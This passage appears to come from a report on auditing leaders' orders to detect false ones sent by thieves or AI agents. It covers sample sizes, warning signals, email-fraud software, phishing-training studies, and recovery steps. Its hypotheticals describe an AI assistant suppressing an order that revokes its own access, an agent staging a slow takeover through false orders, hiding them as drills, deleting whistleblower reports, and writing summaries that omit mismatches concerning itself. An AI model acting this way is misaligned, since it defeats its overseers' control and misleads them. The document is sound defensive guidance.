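| The leader recorded an order that staff didn't carry out | Someone blocked or deleted it | Staff are still working on it, or are holding it for a check | Asks the intended recipient whether it arrived |
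| Both lists include the order, but the details differ | Someone altered it, or a summary dropped a condition | The leader corrected it later and only one side noted the change | Compares both versions with the signed original |

The second kind of mismatch is easy to neglect because no money goes missing. But suppose the chief executive emails an order to revoke his AI assistant's access, and the assistant, which handles his mail, never delivers it. Staff can't report an order they didn't receive, so only his own list of orders would reveal the problem.

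Most mismatches will be innocent. If leaders forget to record 2 percent of their orders, comparing all 20,000 orders will turn up about 400 innocent mismatches. If four orders are false, about 1 mismatch in 100 is a false order. If leaders forget 0.5 percent, about 1 in 26 is false, so careful record-keeping makes the audit much easier.

### How many orders to check

Checking a random sample is cheaper than comparing everything. If a share *p* of all orders is false, the chance that a sample of *n* orders contains no false ones is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. Suppose 200 of the firm's 20,000 orders, or 1 percent, are false. The chance that a sample of 300 misses them all is

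0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

so the auditor finds at least one about 95 percent of the time.

If only 4 orders are false, the same sample finds one just 6 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent, the auditor needs a sample so large that all four false orders would escape it only 5 percent of the time. Each one escapes with probability 1 − *n*/20,000, so

(1 − *n*/20,000)⁴ ≈ 0.05

which gives an *n* of about 10,500, more than half of all the orders. At $20 an order, that would cost $210,000, compared with $6,000 for the sample of 300.

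If a sample of 300 orders contains no false ones, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 200 orders were false overall. That would be reassuring about a slow takeover, which needs many orders, but it is weak evidence against a single large theft. The firm should therefore compare every critical order with the leaders' records and sample the routine ones. If it has 1,000 critical orders a year, comparing them all costs $20,000 and will find all four false orders, provided that all four are critical and the leaders' records are accurate. For sensitive orders, which fall in between, comparing one in four would find at least one of four false orders about 68 percent of the time.

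These figures hold only if the auditor recognizes every false order in the sample. An auditor who recognizes 90 percent of them would need to sample about 330 orders instead of 300.

Spreading the sample over the year gives earlier warning than one annual audit. If the auditor checks 25 orders a month and 1 percent are false, the auditor finds the first false one after four months on average, though there is a 22 percent chance of finding none in the first six months.

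Auditors can check fewer orders if they know where to look. Suppose all 200 false orders went through one assistant that handles 2,000 orders a year. A random sample of 30 of that assistant's orders would include at least one false order about 96 percent of the time.

### Signals that suggest where to look

The firm can track a few patterns and sample more heavily wherever one changes, though none of them is evidence of wrongdoing by itself. ACFE reports that 84 percent of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioral warning sign, but it doesn't report how many of their honest colleagues had shown one.

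| Signal | Why it could matter | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More changes to approval rules or callback numbers | Someone may be removing checks before using the gap | A reorganization or new software |
| Fewer decisions made face to face | The leader may no longer be making them | Travel, illness or more remote work |
| More orders through one assistant or account | One fault or intruder could affect them all | The assistant is good at its job, or a colleague has left |
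| More orders just below a limit | The sender may know where checks begin | A common supplier's standard price falls there |
| The leader rejects fewer AI recommendations | He may have stopped reading them | The recommendations have improved |
| Fewer staff questions reach the leader | Something else may be answering them | His orders have become clearer |

An alarm that only compares each month with the one before can miss a slow change. If it goes off only when orders rise by at least 10 percent in a month, orders through one assistant could grow by 5 percent every month without triggering it and be up about 80 percent after a year. The auditor should also compare each month with a fixed period, such as the last quarter before the assistant had access to the leader's accounts.

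Some firms make employees take vacations or change jobs so that someone else does their work and may notice a fraud. In cases collected by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, the median fraud lasted 8 months at organizations with such a rule and 12 months at those without one. The rule may not explain the whole difference, because firms that have it probably have other good controls. A firm could do the same with an AI assistant by withdrawing its access for a week and seeing which kinds of instructions stop.

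### Software that looks for unusual email

Software can watch for sudden changes in email. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (2019) describes BEC-Guard, a program that learns an organization's normal communication patterns from its past mail. One part analyzes each email's header, which holds details such as the sender's address. Another searches the text for suspicious links and for phrases associated with this kind of fraud. On a dataset with more than 4,000 attacks, 98.2 percent of the program's alarms were correct. It wrongly flagged fewer than one in five million emails.

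That false alarm rate is extremely low. UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system, receives about 30 million emails a month, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). At BEC-Guard's rate, it would get at most six false alarms a month, compared with 30,000 from software that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of emails.

The precision figure applies only where attacks are about as common as in the test. If the program wrongly flags one email in five million and 98.2 percent of its alarms are correct, it must correctly flag about 11 emails per million. In an organization with a tenth as many attacks, precision would fall to about 85 percent, and with a hundredth as many, to about 35 percent, which would still be high enough to justify a phone call.

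Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks the software missed, and a test from 2019 can't show how well it handles emails written by today's language models. A slow takeover from the leader's real account is even harder to detect, because the email header is correct. If an agent was already sending the leader's mail when the software began learning, the software learned to treat the agent's orders as normal. Email software is therefore more useful against outside impostors than as a replacement for comparing records.

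### Testing staff with false orders

Harmless test orders, or drills, can show how often staff catch false orders. A board member should authorize each drill in writing, and the payee should be an account the firm owns, so that no money is lost if staff carry out the order. The list of drills, like the auditor's list of errors planted in proposals, should be kept on paper, because an agent that could read it might pass off a false order as a drill. Staff should report every suspicious order, even one they assume is a test.

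Firms often hope that drills will also make staff more vigilant. The best evidence on this comes from *phishing*, in which an email tricks the reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed an eight-month randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, in which more than 19,500 employees received one simulated phishing email a month. Four groups saw a training page whenever they clicked the link, and a fifth group saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was just 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's.

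Which email people received affected click rates far more than the training did. 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8 percent for one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once.

The effect was small partly because people ignored the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who had completed an interactive session were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, although they may have been more careful to begin with. The mandatory annual security course didn't seem to help, since employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

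Other studies disagree about how well such training works. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training could make people more likely to fall for phishing. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) warns that it can leave employees overconfident. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), however, reports that regular simulated emails with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52 percent within six to eight months, though it acknowledges that its design did not rule out every other explanation. The San Diego trial is the better guide because it compared trained and untrained employees who had received the same emails, while the 52 percent figure only measures change over time.

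Suppose a thief emails a link to 50 employees, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of clicking it. The chance that at least one clicks is 99.5 percent. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3 percent, the chance that at least one clicks is still 98.7 percent. Fewer people would obey a false order to pay €2 million, because that is a bigger step than clicking a link, but a firm still shouldn't count on vigilance. Drills are more useful for finding out whether staff make the required callback and which departments skip it.

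By the same arithmetic, the firm will almost certainly hear about the email if each of the 50 employees has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports detected new phishing campaigns quickly and that people kept reporting over long periods. Reporting helps much less when a false order goes to a single finance officer.

Tips are also the most common way organizations discover internal fraud, accounting for 43 percent of ACFE's cases. Employees at organizations with fraud training were only about 1.2 times as likely as other employees to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, after adjusting for how common training was. ACFE says they were more than twice as likely, because 71 percent of employee whistleblowers had been trained. But 67 percent of the organizations trained their employees, so most tips would have come from trained people anyway.

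Whistleblowers mostly used web forms and email, which an AI agent with enough access could read or delete. A firm should therefore also give staff a way to reach a board member by telephone or on paper.

### Taking back control

Suppose the auditor finds a dozen orders from the chief operating officer's account that he never gave. The firm doesn't yet know whether a thief or an AI agent sent them, or what else has changed. It can take these steps:

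1. Stop critical actions. The head of risk, or any two board members, suspends payments to new payees, credential resets, rule changes and software releases. Payroll continues. If money may have left, someone else calls the banks at the same moment.
2. Meet in person. The leaders gather without phones or computers. Someone walks to their offices or calls them to arrange the meeting, since the firm's calendar may be compromised.
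3. Establish who holds authority, using records outside the affected systems. These might include the bank's list of authorized signatories, the public company register and the law firm's signed copies of board minutes.
4. Reissue keys. The firm first cuts off every agent and connected app, because one that still had access might intercept the new credentials. It then cancels the old keys, and each leader registers a new one in person.
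5. Review past orders. The auditor starts with changes to rules, payees and access rights, because any of these could defeat the new checks.
6. Resume critical actions one kind at a time, with a callback for every order until the review is finished.

The third step matters because someone who controls the firm's files could alter the record of who is in charge. Forged board minutes fooled both AI agents running the Wall Street Journal's vending machine, and a well-made forgery in the right folder might fool people too.

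How far back a review should go depends on who or what is suspected. In 2023 the insurer Coalition found that intruders had spent an average of 42 days inside a victim's network before redirecting a payment. If the suspect is an AI agent, it may have had access for much longer, so the review should go back to the day it was connected.

An executive could misuse the freeze procedure by declaring an emergency to lock out a rival. The freeze should therefore only stop actions and never transfer anyone's powers. It should also end after two days unless the board meets in person and renews it.

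Thieves fake emergencies as well. Coalition's *Bank Impersonation* (2026) describes callers who pose as a bank's fraud department and warn of a suspicious transfer, such as $500,000 to Hong Kong. They ask the employee for a login code to "stop" it, then use the code to log in and send dozens of small payments. Even in a real emergency, staff should hang up and call the bank at the number on file.

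### How speed affects the recovery of money

Banks can sometimes freeze stolen money before the thieves move it on. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the bureau's recovery team acted on 3,900 incidents in 2025 involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft. The team got $679 million of that frozen, or 58 percent. The rate was 61 percent for transfers within the United States and about 52 percent for transfers abroad. Simpson and Moore's *Empirical Analysis of Losses from Business-Email Compromise* found a similar pattern in FBI data from 2017, when thieves got away with money in 77 percent of cross-border cases and 56 percent of domestic ones.

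The typical victim probably recovers less than the FBI's recent figures suggest. Those figures cover only incidents in which the team took action, and a bank may freeze money without returning it. Coalition's policyholders got back at least some of their money in 32 percent of the cases they reported in 2025.

The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN (2026), says it is most likely to stop or recover a transfer if the victim reports it within 72 hours. Australian police told iTnews that victims who recovered money had usually reported the theft within 24 hours (*Australian Federal Police claw back $45m lost to BEC scammers*).

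The Singapore Police Force (2026) describes a trading firm that sent $6.6 million to a false supplier's account in Oman. The real supplier exposed the fraud the next day, and the police and their partners recovered everything. The fraud against Fideuram came to light on the third day, and by one account the bank got back about €53 million.

Stolen money can sometimes be recovered even when the theft is reported late. In 2024 another Singapore firm sent $42.3 million to a false supplier and didn't notice for four days, yet the authorities recovered most of it, according to INTERPOL's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam*. Australian Federal Police's *Police recover $777,000 of a victim's funds stolen in BEC scam* (2024) concerns a home buyer who reported a theft after two days and got back 96 percent of her money, but waited nearly a year for it. Police forces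 publicize their successes, so these cases don't show a victim's usual chances of recovery.

A monthly comparison would often find a false payment after the 72-hour window for freezing it has closed. The firm should have its auditor compare critical payments with the leaders' records every day and sample routine orders monthly.

A firm can also save time by preparing the paperwork in advance. FinCEN requires the date, the amount, a summary of the fraud, and the name, number, bank and bank's country for both accounts. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises victims to request a recall from their own bank, along with a letter of indemnity, which protects a bank against losses from returning the money. The FBI has seen account takeovers with 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts, so the firm needs a quick way to export the details of every payment.

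### When the auditor also relies on AI

An auditor may use AI to match thousands of orders with the leaders' records. To avoid sharing a weakness with the leaders' AI assistant, the auditor's software should use a different model, run outside the firm's network and have read-only access to the records.

People can do the most important parts without it. At five minutes an order, a yearly sample of 300 takes 25 hours, and comparing all 1,000 critical orders takes about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks. The auditor can choose the sample by rolling ten-sided dice after each month's records are closed, so no software can predict which orders a person will examine.

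For the remaining orders, the auditor can test the software by planting mismatches in a copy of the records. If the software finds all 59 of 59 planted mismatches, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of mismatches like those, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 percent. False orders in the real records may be harder to find than the planted mismatches.

An outside auditor adds independence, but the firm has to ask for this work specifically. In ACFE's study, 83 percent of the victim organizations had outside audits of their financial statements, but those audits were the first to detect only a few percent of the frauds. Surprise audits look more promising. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months at organizations that used them and 16 months at those that didn't, though other differences between the organizations may explain part of the gap.

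Someone also has to check the auditor. A board member can pick ten of the 300 sampled orders and ask the leaders about them in person. If the auditor's findings were wrong for 20 percent of the sample, checking ten orders would reveal at least one error about 89 percent of the time. The board should hear the results directly from the auditor, because a summary written by an AI assistant could leave out a mismatch that concerns the assistant.
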